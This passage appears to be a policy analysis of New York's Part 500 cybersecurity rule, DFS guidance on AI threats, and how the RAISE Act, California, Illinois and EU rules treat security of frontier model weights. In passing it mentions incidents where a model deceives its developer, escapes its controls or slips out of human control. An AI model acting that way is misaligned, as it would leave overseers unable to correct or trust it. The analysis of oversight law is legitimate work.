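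DFS must now consider a firm's financial resources when it sets a penalty, but these figures don't suggest a consistent relation between resources and penalties. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, which would have been over $1.2 billion for PayPal. Regulators rarely come near that maximum, but the possibility of a fine that size gives a large company reason to worry.

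By a rough calculation, the fines alone should have little influence on a firm. DFS regulates more than 3,000 institutions, and the 19 firms in the table settled over less than six years, so about one institution in 900 paid a penalty in an average year. If the full list is twice as long, the rate is one in 450. At $2 million a case, the expected penalty is then about $4,400 a year per institution, much less than a security engineer earns in a month.

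Firms have other reasons to comply. A breach brings lawsuits, lost customers and repair bills that can far exceed the fine, and a bank on bad terms with its examiners may have more trouble getting its next merger approved. A firm that has just had a breach is also much more likely to be penalized. Still, a small fine that usually follows a breach gives little incentive to a company that thinks a breach is unlikely.

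Cybersecurity is only one part of the department's enforcement work. DFS collected $575 million in penalties of all kinds over five years, according to *New York financial regulator marks 15 years, cites consumer recoveries* (2026). The largest total in the table, $19.125 million from the eight auto insurance companies, is about 3% of that.

### Has security improved?

James E. Lee, president of the Identity Theft Resource Center, told LaMantia that the Rocket settlement demonstrated the strength of New York's rules and that consumers "should feel good about it". The settlement does show that DFS can enforce the rules. But consent orders can't show whether the rules have made firms safer, because they cover firms that failed and leave out those that stopped the same kind of attack.

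Raw incident counts don't help much either. DFS began collecting 72-hour notices only when Part 500 took effect, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. A rise in notices could mean more attacks, better detection, or greater fear of the penalty for not reporting. National figures are even less informative. LaMantia cites a rise of nearly 20% in identity theft reports in 2025, to more than 1.3 million, but a rule for one industry in one state would barely affect that number.

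It is easy to read too much into a single incident. *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms* (Pape, 2026) reports that in August 2026 DFS, which had already warned banks about a flaw in some IT software, acknowledged that the flaw had affected companies it supervises. The incident shows that covered firms are still vulnerable to their suppliers, but it does not show whether the warning spared many more firms or changed nothing.

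The evidence is better for some of the controls than for the rule as a whole. In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, Meyer and colleagues (2023) studied Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They estimated that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by about 99% overall, and by nearly as much for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers worked with Microsoft, which sells the product, and customers who turn on a second factor may be more careful in other ways. The control would be worth having even if the figure were a good deal lower.

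If the 2023 amendment caused many firms to turn on multi-factor authentication, it very likely prevented some break-ins, but it is unclear how many firms did so because of the rule. Large banks mostly had multi-factor authentication for remote access years ago, and cyber insurers often demand it. The amendment may have mostly affected smaller firms and office log-ins, where the danger is lower. DFS could settle this by publishing what its examiners found before and after the deadline.

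A good study would compare firms that had to follow Part 500 with similar firms that didn't, before and after the rule changed. The second group is hard to find because most large financial firms do business in New York, and a national insurer is unlikely to run a weaker security program in Ohio than in New York. The comparison firms would therefore have adopted much of Part 500 too, and the study would understate the rule's effect.

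The size limits offer a way around this. Before the 2023 amendment, a firm qualified for the small-business exemption if it had fewer than 10 employees, less than $5 million in revenue, or few enough assets. DFS raised the employee limit to 20 and the revenue limit to $7.5 million. Some firms between the old and new limits no longer had to run penetration tests or encrypt their data under the rule, while slightly larger firms still did. If security at the newly exempt firms fell behind security at the larger ones, that would be fairly strong evidence that the duties had improved security. Iliev used a similar cutoff to study the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

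Such a study should not rely on breaches that firms report themselves, because the rule affects reporting as well as security. Researchers could scan firms' internet-facing systems for unpatched software, look for employees' passwords on criminal markets, or use claims data from cyber insurers. Breaches are also too rare to study in small groups. If 2% of firms had a serious breach each year and the rule cut that to 1%, a study would need to follow about 2,300 firms in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There probably aren't that many firms near the cutoff, so it would be more practical to measure something much more common, such as unpatched software.

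Researchers have done something like this for data breach disclosure laws, which require companies to tell people about breaches. States passed these laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, could compare states before and after adoption. Using reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009, they found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. This modest benefit came from disclosure to customers, who could then freeze their credit or change their passwords. People outside an AI developer, by contrast, can do little to protect its model weights after learning that they have been stolen.

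### What compliance costs

Any benefit has to be weighed against the cost, and the evidence on cost is also weak. One study, commissioned by the National Automobile Dealers Association, estimated that an FTC rule modeled largely on Part 500 would cost an average dealership about $294,000 upfront and about $277,000 a year afterwards.

The association submitted those figures while arguing against the rule, so they are more likely to be too high than too low. Dealerships also differ from banks, because a dealership may have no security staff at all, while a bank already employs people to do much of what Part 500 requires. The useful number would be what a firm spends only because of the rule. Even the firm itself can't easily work that out, because the same engineer who prepares evidence for DFS also fixes the problems it reveals.

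How much the rule must reduce the risk of a breach to justify its cost depends on the harm a breach would cause. If compliance cost a firm $277,000 a year and a serious breach caused $10 million in total losses, the rule would have to lower the yearly chance of a breach by about 2.8 percentage points to pay for itself. If the losses were $1 billion, a reduction of only about 0.03 points would be enough. Weak evidence from dealerships and small lenders therefore can't show whether the rule would be worth its cost for AI developers, whose losses could be much larger.

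### The regulators who copied it

JD Supra reports that DFS has long claimed Part 500 served as a model for others, including the FTC, several states and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The claim is fair. The NAIC, through which state insurance regulators draft common rules, adopted its Insurance Data Security Model Law in October 2017. A model law has no force until a state legislature passes it, and about half the states have passed this one, often with changes. Under a drafting note in the model law, a firm that complies with Part 500 also counts as complying with the model law.

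The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers financial companies that federal banking regulators don't supervise, such as mortgage lenders, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. The original version, from the early 2000s, required these companies to have a security program but let them decide most of what it contained. In 2019 the FTC proposed adding specific requirements, which it said it based primarily on Part 500 and the NAIC model. It adopted them in 2021, and most took effect in June 2023.

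All three rules require a risk assessment, a person in charge of security, and a program based on the assessment. They differ in how much they let the firm decide.

| | Part 500 today | FTC Safeguards Rule | NAIC model law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | For anyone accessing any system, or an approved equivalent | For anyone accessing any system, or an approved equivalent | Among measures the firm adopts if appropriate |
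| Penetration tests | Yearly | Yearly, unless the firm has continuous monitoring | Regular testing, with no set schedule |
| Yearly filing with the regulator | Certification or acknowledgment | None | Certification by insurers to their home state |
| Notice of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 30 days, if at least 500 consumers are affected | Within 72 hours |

The FTC and DFS copied from each other. In 2021, the FTC required multi-factor authentication for anyone accessing any information system, and DFS adopted very similar wording two years later. By then the FTC had imposed the requirement on firms as small as car dealers, which made it harder for banks to argue that they couldn't comply.

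If several regulators adopt a design, and thousands of firms of different kinds operate under it without great disruption, the design is at least workable, meaning that firms can understand it and examiners can apply it. That is of some use to anyone drafting a rule for AI developers, since an untested design might prove impossible to follow.

But the regulators who copied Part 500 can't have done so because it had reduced breaches. The NAIC adopted its model seven months after Part 500 took effect, before firms had filed any annual certifications. The FTC made its proposal in 2019, before DFS had brought its first enforcement case. Regulators have good practical reasons to borrow from each other, since a text that has survived one round of industry comments saves work and companies prefer similar rules everywhere. Neither reason depends on whether the rule makes anyone safer, so the twenty-five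 adoptions don't show that it does.

Other regulators' copying of New York's rule has also made its effect harder to measure, because every state that adopts the model law removes some firms from the comparison group. Researchers could still use the differences between the rules. The FTC left out the annual certification, for example, so they could compare mortgage lenders that DFS licenses with similar lenders that answer only to the FTC and to states with no certification of their own. DFS also examines its lenders on site, so the study would have to separate the effect of certification from the effect of those examinations.

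## How is the regulation kept current, and does it already reach AI companies?

DFS has substantially rewritten Part 500 only once since 2017. Between amendments it relies on *industry letters*, which it publishes online and addresses to the firms it supervises. Since October 2024 it has used several to tell banks and insurers how AI changes their risks.

A DFS letter can't create a legal duty by itself. New York's administrative procedure law generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it, with an exception for explanations that have no legal effect of their own. But many terms in Part 500 need explaining, such as the requirement that firms fix weaknesses in a "timely" way. If DFS has told every bank by letter that attackers now exploit new flaws within days, a bank that takes two months to patch its website will struggle to call that timely.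 DFS would penalize the bank for violating Part 500, and the letter would help show what Part 500 required.

### The letters on AI

DFS acknowledged the security risks of AI in its replies to comments on the 2023 amendments, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out. Its letter of October 16, 2024 covered both criminals who use AI and the AI systems firms run themselves. Then-superintendent Adrienne Harris wrote that AI let criminals operate "at greater scale and speed" but also improved firms' defenses, Insurance Journal reported. One concern was deepfakes, or convincing fake recordings of real people. A criminal who can imitate an executive's voice may persuade a help desk to reset a password, so DFS recommended second factors that a deepfake can't defeat, such as physical security keys.

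DFS published two more letters on May 21, 2026. One lists measures for firms to consider when cyber threats are unusually high. The other, an advisory to CISOs, identifies frontier AI models as a reason to consider those measures. Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues (2026), in *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks*, think Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model prompted the advisory. Mythos had reportedly found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

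The advisory defines frontier models by their ability to "amplify the potency, scale, and speed" of finding and exploiting weaknesses, while the RAISE Act defines them by the amount of computation used in training. A small model that is very good at hacking could therefore count as a frontier model under the advisory without making its developer a frontier developer under the RAISE Act.

Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* counts 20 measures in the general letter, from closing unused network ports to testing backups. The advisory refers CISOs to most of them and adds four recommendations:

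- reconsider how quickly the firm fixes weaknesses, because attackers will exploit AI-discovered flaws sooner;
- map the firm's dependence on its vendors and coordinate with them;
- give AI-written code extra testing and human review before using it;
- check whether logging and alerts can keep pace with AI-assisted attacks.

DFS meant the 20 measures for periods of heightened threat. But Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026) says that each new model raises the general threat level, so the heightened environment will become "the new normal". If that is right, DFS has in effect added permanent advice that goes beyond the minimum requirements in Part 500.

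In its September 2026 letter on risk assessments, DFS gave the launch of powerful AI models as an example of a market development that can require a firm to update its assessment, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. The trigger in Part 500 is "a change in the business or technology". DFS's reading, which includes other companies' technology, makes more sense than the argument a bank could make that only its own technology counts, because a better hacking tool can endanger a bank that has changed nothing. DFS's reading is hard to apply in practice because developers release new models every few weeks, and each firm has to decide which releases are material.

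In the same letter, DFS asked about reliance on a single provider, which its earlier guidance on vendors had not covered (Pape, 2026, *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure*). So DFS uses new letters to fill gaps in both the regulation and its earlier letters.

On December 3, 2026, DFS issued a request for information about AI agents that carry out a customer's instructions with little human involvement. It asked how banks, financial technology companies and AI developers deploy and supervise these agents (Faridi, 2026, *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight*). Acting superintendent Asrow had raised the subject in a speech in June. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York's Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce* describes the department as working out how its existing consumer protections apply when an agent makes a purchase or arranges a loan.

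Questions from a regulator can influence firms before any rule exists. In 2015, two years before Part 500 took effect, DFS sent insurers cybersecurity questions. Debevoise's *DFS Expands Its Cyber Focus to Insurers* (2015) called this "regulation by implication" because the questions suggested which answers DFS would prefer. DFS required those insurers to respond and then followed up in its examinations, whereas the new request is more exploratory and is mainly about customers rather than the security of AI models.

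### Fast advice with uncertain legal force

DFS can issue letters much faster than it can amend the regulation. The 2023 amendments took more than three years to negotiate and phase in. But when hackers attacked a program that IT providers use to manage their customers' computers, DFS alerted firms on August 11, 2026, one day after the software's maker published an update about the attack. According to Cooley's *NYDFS Issues Real-Time Alert on Software Exploitation*, DFS told firms to find out immediately whether they or their vendors used the program, confirm that they had patched it, and look for signs of a break-in. Cooley calls the real-time alert a notable departure from DFS's usual approach.

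But DFS issues letters without the public comments that improve a regulation, so nobody outside the department has a formal chance to correct them. In 2023, for example, commenters got DFS to fix the regulation's draft definition of a privileged account.

It can also be hard to tell which advice goes beyond the rule. The May guidance exceeds Part 500's minimum "in some instances", but Greenberg Traurig notes that DFS doesn't identify them. One fairly clear instance is that DFS recommends multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, while Part 500 still allows codes sent by text message. DFS's examples are hardware tokens and apps with *number matching*, in which the user copies a number from the log-in screen into the app. Number matching would have made it harder for Rocket's employees to approve hackers' log-in requests. But the federal cybersecurity agency CISA considers it only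 a stopgap, because a fake website can show the victim the real number.

Firms have good reason to treat this advice as binding. Greenberg Traurig describes a "well-established pattern" in which DFS's non-binding guidance becomes the benchmark for examinations and enforcement, and advises firms to record their reasons for declining any measure. Cozen O'Connor's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Cybersecurity Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats the first AI letter as a guide to likely enforcement issues. After an October 2025 letter on vendors, Data Protection Report's *NYDFS releases guidance on third party service provider risks* (2025) told firms to update their policies and contracts so that they could certify compliance in April 2026, although firms certify compliance only with the regulation itself and not with DFS's letters.

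In an earlier example of this pattern, DFS sent insurers a letter in February 2021 warning of data thefts through online quote tools. Most of its later fines against auto insurers involved that weakness. DFS imposed the fines under Part 500, and some of the thefts had begun before the warning. Still, an insurer that ignored the letter would have had trouble arguing that it couldn't have foreseen the problem in its risk assessment.

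Explaining why it rejected a few of the 20 measures is modest work for a large bank and may be useful. Small firms get less help, since the May letters apply even to those exempt from much of Part 500. In theory, a six-person brokerage should consider all 20 measures and read an advisory addressed to CISOs, though it may not have one. DFS could remove much of the uncertainty by marking which measures the regulation already requires.

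### AI developers with a licensed affiliate

The letters are addressed to firms that use AI or face attacks from it, but Part 500 also reaches some AI companies, including through affiliates that need a DFS license. Money transmitters need one, and large technology groups often have a money transmitter subsidiary. Google and Meta, which both train very large AI models, have long had payments subsidiaries licensed in New York, as has Amazon. (The multistate licensing register, NMLS, shows who currently holds a license.) It is less clear whether OpenAI or Anthropic has such an affiliate. Selling access to a model doesn't require a money transmitter license, and offering an agent that shops for its user probably doesn't either if a separate licensed company moves the money.

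The payments subsidiary is the covered entity. If it adopts parts of its parent's security program, DFS can ask for the documents on those parts and so learn something about the parent's security.

That view probably doesn't extend to the model weights. The test for business information is harm to the covered entity. The weights normally belong to the parent or another subsidiary, and the payments company could keep processing payments even if a thief copied them. For the same reason, the payments company probably wouldn't have to report the theft. A covered entity must report an incident at an affiliate only if the incident affects the covered entity in a way the rule lists, such as by threatening material harm to its normal operations.

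The weights may get some incidental protection if employees of the payments company and the AI laboratory use the same log-in system, since the requirement for multi-factor authentication may then benefit both. But the group can give the laboratory a separate system at any time, and might do so partly to keep DFS out of the laboratory.

The result would be different if the developer itself held the license, as Carnival did. It would then have to protect its weights under Part 500, since their theft would almost certainly harm its business. A developer therefore has a good reason to put any licensed business in a subsidiary. Like Carnival, it could also give up the license.

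### AI companies as vendors

The second route is much more common. Under section 500.11, a covered entity must have written policies for its *third-party service providers*, meaning outside companies that serve it and have access to its nonpublic information. An AI company becomes one when, for example, an insurer sends it claims files to summarize. If the insurer runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the model's developer has no access to the files, so it isn't a service provider.

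The insurer must assess the risk each vendor poses, set minimum security practices, investigate the vendor before hiring it, and check on it periodically. Its policies must also cover, where relevant, contract terms or other checks on the vendor's access controls, encryption, incident notices and promises about security. The October 2025 letter adds detail and covers the relationship from selection to termination, as Alston & Bird explains. DFS based it on recent examinations and investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Raises Standards for Third-Party Cybersecurity Vendors* (2025).

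In that letter, DFS also suggests that contracts cover acceptable uses of AI and whether the vendor may train models on the firm's data, National Law Review reports. An insurer might therefore forbid an AI company to train on its claims files and require the company to encrypt them and delete them when the contract ends.

These duties apply to the AI company only through the contract. Vendors aren't directly subject to Part 500, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) notes. If the AI company breaks its promises, the insurer can sue or end the contract, but DFS can penalize only the insurer. American Banker's *New York says banks are responsible for vendors' cyber risk* quotes the department's letter as saying that banks "may not delegate responsibility for compliance" to vendors. The department also plans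 to review firms' vendor practices in examinations, according to Nelson Mullins' *NYDFS Issues Additional Guidance on Managing Risks Related to Third-Party Service Providers*.

How well this works depends on the customer's bargaining power. Pape (2026), in *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech*, cites a survey in which only 58% of community and midsize banks had the right to audit their IT provider. A local credit union is even less likely to get an inspector into OpenAI. A group of the largest banks might manage it, but they would want to inspect the systems that handle their customers' data, which may be separate from the ones that store an unreleased model.

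Section 500.11 could cover some weights in one unusual case. Models can memorize parts of their training data, so if a developer adapts a model using an insurer's claims files, the adapted weights may contain policyholders' details. The insurer would then have good reason to demand protection for those weights. Banning training on the files would be better for policyholders, but the contract would then not require any protection for weights.

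If a thief broke into the AI company and copied its most advanced model but left the insurer's files alone, the AI company wouldn't have to tell the insurer under a contract that required only the incident notice described in section 500.11. That notice covers events that affect the insurer's own systems or data. The insurer would then have nothing to report to DFS.

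## What do frontier AI laws now require for security?

Unlike Part 500, New York's RAISE Act mentions model weights, but it sets no minimum level of security for them. Each large developer describes its own protections in a published *frontier AI framework*, which it must then follow.

The amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) lists ten subjects that a framework must describe "in detail". Most concern *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if it involves the model doing something on a short list, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Only one subject is about protecting model weights, and it covers threats from both outsiders and the developer's own staff.

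### A standard the developer sets for itself

The duty to follow the framework constrains a developer most when its promises are precise. Suppose a developer publishes a framework stating that only 40 employees can access its model weights, that each uses a physical security key, and that managers review the access list every quarter. If the developer lets 200 employees have access or skips a review, it breaks the law, even if nobody steals the weights.

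Suppose a second developer writes only that it "maintains strong access controls appropriate to the risk". It could do almost anything without clearly breaking that promise. A precise commitment therefore carries more legal risk under the act than a vague one, which gives developers a bad incentive to be vague.

The requirement to describe practices "in detail" limits this somewhat, because the state can also sue a developer whose framework doesn't comply with the act. But the act doesn't define how much detail is enough. A developer may redact whatever it must to protect its cybersecurity, its trade secrets, public safety or national security. It has to explain the nature of each redaction where it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A redacted promise presumably still binds the developer, but the public can't check it, and the act doesn't require the developer to send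 DIGIT the full version.

A developer can also lower its own standard. It must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The first developer could raise its limit from 40 people to 200 and explain that it needed more engineers. The main deterrent would be bad publicity, which might not come until a month after the change.

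It is also unclear which weights are "unreleased". OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models over the internet but don't release the weights. The duty covers those models if "unreleased" describes the weights, but ends when a model goes on sale if the word describes the model. Elsewhere, the act uses "release date" for a model rather than its weights, which supports the second reading. But the first makes much more sense, because a thief can do plenty of damage with a model that already has customers.

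Finally, a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less in the previous year doesn't have to write a framework. An AI company can raise and spend billions of dollars before it sells much, so a developer exempt from this part of the act might still have some of the most dangerous weights in the world.

### False statements, penalties and registration

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". If an executive said that the company encrypted its weights, and sincerely believed it but never asked anyone, the statement would probably not count as reasonable.

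However, the act doesn't require anyone to state that the company complied. A bank's chief executive and CISO must sign a compliance filing every April, but a developer that suspects its staff have ignored the framework doesn't have to say so. The nearest equivalent is the report a large developer publishes with each new model, which must summarize the steps it took to fulfill the framework for that model. No executive has to sign the report, and a developer that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish one.

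The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to follow the framework, making a banned statement, and failing to report an incident or publish a required document. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for a first violation equals less than 18 hours of revenue. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

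The penalty section covers only large developers. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but the Attorney General can't seek these penalties against it.

Large developers must also file a *disclosure statement* with DIGIT before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. DIGIT opened its filing portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under the act, the statement must give the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, none of which concerns security. A developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes, and must pay a share of DIGIT's costs.

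DIGIT, the office that receives developers' reports under the RAISE Act, can impose its own penalties only for registration failures, such as $1,000 for each day without a required filing. For other violations, it has to persuade the Attorney General to sue. The Attorney General announced a unit for AI cases on November 17 and is still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes. Under Part 500, by contrast, DFS both examines firms and penalizes them.

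### Which thefts a developer must report

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a *critical safety incident* to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

Suppose hackers working for a foreign government copy a developer's best unreleased model in March. The developer discovers the theft in April and has no evidence that anyone has been harmed, so it doesn't have to tell DIGIT. In October a criminal group uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and two patients die. The 72 hours start only when the developer has reason to connect those deaths to its stolen model. That may never happen, because the developer can't see what anyone does with the copy.

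The rest of the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, injuries from loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. None of these includes a person quietly copying a file. Developers must also warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours about an imminent danger to life, but only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident.

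New York nearly had a broader rule. Under the version the governor signed in December 2025, reportable incidents included unauthorized access to model weights or their release, as JD Supra describes, and an incident only had to increase the risk of critical harm to qualify. That version also called for "reasonable" cybersecurity protections that would work against sophisticated attackers. In a signing memo quoted by DWT, the governor criticized broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the March 2026 amendments replaced the text with wording close to California's.

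A regulator needs some threshold to avoid receiving reports of minor incidents, such as an employee opening the wrong folder. But the act could have required reports of any confirmed unauthorized copying of a frontier model's weights, since such incidents should be rare and each would matter a great deal.

### The RAISE Act and Part 500 compared

The table sets the act beside the rule that DFS applies to banks and insurers.

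| | Part 500 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum controls | Several, including multi-factor authentication, yearly penetration tests and encryption in transit | None, but a large developer must follow the practices in its framework |
| Executive signature | The highest-ranking executive and the CISO sign a yearly filing | None |
| Document access | DFS can demand all records relevant to the security program | The public sees a redacted framework. DIGIT gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, with no express right to inspect security records |
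| Audits | Independent audits for the largest firms, at intervals based on their risk assessments | None, although the framework must describe the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk |
| Incident trigger | Likely material harm to operations, ransomware in a material part of the systems, or a duty to notify another government body | For weight theft, only death or bodily injury |
| Penalties | Amounts come from other state laws. GEICO paid $9.75 million in a joint settlement with the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation, if the Attorney General sues |

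Part 500 is stricter in every row, but its incident trigger, if applied unchanged to AI developers, might miss the same silent theft of weights that the RAISE Act misses. When someone copies a developer's weights, the developer still has them and its service keeps running. Its lawyers could therefore argue that the theft did no material harm to "normal operations" and that no other law required notice.

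The act requires large developers to send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. DFS doesn't routinely get comparable summaries from banks. A summary might mention security if, for example, the developer worried that a model could escape its controls, but that depends on what the developer chose to assess.

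### Could DIGIT require security controls?

Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It also lets DIGIT consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers submit their frameworks. DWT calls the rulemaking authority broad and notes that California's law gives its agency nothing similar. Could DIGIT use this authority to require, for example, that every large developer encrypt its weights?

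The case for this power rests on the first sentence, which isn't limited to reporting. The second gives examples of what DIGIT may do without ruling out anything else. The legislature also put the office inside the department that wrote Part 500 and stated in its findings that safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks.

The case against it is stronger. A rule has to implement something in the act, and the act requires a developer to describe its security practices and follow them. The additional requirements mentioned in section 1429 all involve information. The penalty section allows the Attorney General to sue over missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow a framework, but not over a breach of DIGIT's rules as such. If the legislature had expected DIGIT to require encryption, it would probably have provided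 a penalty for not encrypting.

New York's courts would add another difficulty. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's broad smoking restrictions because the agency had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. The court gave weight to the legislature's repeated failure to agree on restrictions of its own. A developer challenging an encryption rule could point out that the legislature replaced a text that would have required reasonable protections. DFS had a much firmer legal basis for Part 500, which it issued under its broad powers over the firms it licenses.

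So DIGIT probably can't impose named controls under section 1429. It could still do quite a lot with reporting rules:

- define what describing security "in detail" means, so that a framework must state whether the developer encrypts its weights, how many people can reach them and who approves exceptions;
- require large developers to send DIGIT their full frameworks, without redactions;
- require a confidential report of any theft of weights, whether or not it injures anyone;
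- ask for a yearly statement on whether the developer followed its framework.

The first would probably have the most effect, because developers would have a duty to comply with what they publish. A developer could legally answer that it doesn't encrypt its weights, but few would want to publish that, and one that said it did encrypt them would have to do so. The third is more open to challenge, since the legislature deliberately narrowed the definition of an incident. DIGIT would have to present it as additional reporting rather than as a new definition.

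Spangler reports that Governor Hochul said New York could investigate further safeguards, such as an AI "kill switch". A rule requiring one would face the same legal problem as a rule requiring encryption, so the legislature would almost certainly have to pass a law first.

### RAISE Act 2.0

Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill, S10731, in late October 2026. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) describes its main provisions. State-licensed independent examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT could limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop dangerous activities.

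The bill would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. Spending is a better test than revenue for deciding who must protect model weights, because it covers well-funded companies that haven't released a product yet.

The examiners would matter most for security. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators now depend mostly on what companies volunteer or what employees reveal, sometimes sacrificing their careers. He noted that outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in got limited access to company information and only a few days to work. Snyder supports the bill and has reason to stress such problems, but the RAISE Act in its current form wouldn't have given those investigators any more access.

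However, an examiner needs a standard to judge against, and StateScoop doesn't mention any specific security controls in the bill. If the bill has none, an examiner could check whether a developer really limits access to 40 people, but would have to use professional judgment to decide whether 40 is too many.

The bill has not passed. New York's two-year legislative term ends on December 31, 2026, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January.

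### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, a year before New York's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. A large developer can therefore use the same description of its weight security in both states. Like New York's law, SB 53 counts theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury.

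California gives developers 15 days to report an incident to its Office of Emergency Services, compared with 72 hours in New York. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, even for repeat offenses. The state also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for them. The RAISE Act has no such section, although Spangler reports that New York's Attorney General has promoted a whistleblower portal for tech workers. For the security of model weights, California's whistleblower protection may matter more than New York's faster deadline, because an engineer is much more likely than a regulator to notice that a company has stopped following its framework.

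SB 53 leaves much to the officials who implement it. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York's legislature copied most of SB 53's text, so the state's officials will face many of the same questions.

Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because the three states collect similar information, sharing it would help, but it would not alert them to thefts that developers don't have to report. Narayan suggests that New York could share information securely through a platform that financial regulators already use, and the RAISE Act lets DIGIT pass reports to other government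 bodies.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's rules are much more specific about security. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet that duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

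Under that chapter, a developer first sets a *security goal* by naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a government, along with any others it should expect given what its model can do. The developer then adopts measures to meet the goal. The code lists many of these, including:

- a registry of every device and location that stores the weights;
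- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security;
- multi-factor authentication for people who can reach the weights, with a review of their access at least every six months;
- limits on physical access to data centers, and inspections for unauthorized people and devices;
- background checks on staff who could get at the weights.

A developer may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the alternative in the model report it sends to the EU's AI Office. For example, one measure in the code is to keep encryption keys on a particular kind of security chip. A developer that rents computers without that chip could store its keys in a separate locked-down device and explain why they would be just as hard for a thief to extract.

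The code looks a lot like a hybrid rule. It requires a security program and lists specific controls, but the developer's own risk assessment determines which attackers to defend against, and the alternatives it allows resemble Part 500's compensating controls. Unlike Part 500, it doesn't require an executive to certify compliance each year. It is also looser because it allows alternatives to all of its listed measures, while DFS allows none for the yearly penetration test or for encryption in transit. But a developer has to explain its alternatives to the AI Office without being asked, whereas a bank's CISO can approve a substitute that DFS may never see.

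The largest choice the code leaves to developers is their security goal. A developer that doesn't expect a foreign intelligence service to target its model can plan for weaker attackers, and its measures may then be inadequate if one does. The code also exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain very little from stealing them.

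The code's incident rules are better than New York's. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning about it, even if no one has been hurt. The penalties are also much larger. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission could begin imposing them on these providers. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times the RAISE Act's maximum for a repeat violation. A company that hasn't signed the code must still meet the act's general duty, but can try to show that it does so in another way.

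The voluntary European code could also become enforceable in New York, because the RAISE Act requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates international standards and industry best practices. If a developer writes in its New York framework that it follows the code's security measures, the Attorney General can sue when it doesn't. The developer could remove this obligation by changing its framework.

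### The federal bills and preemption

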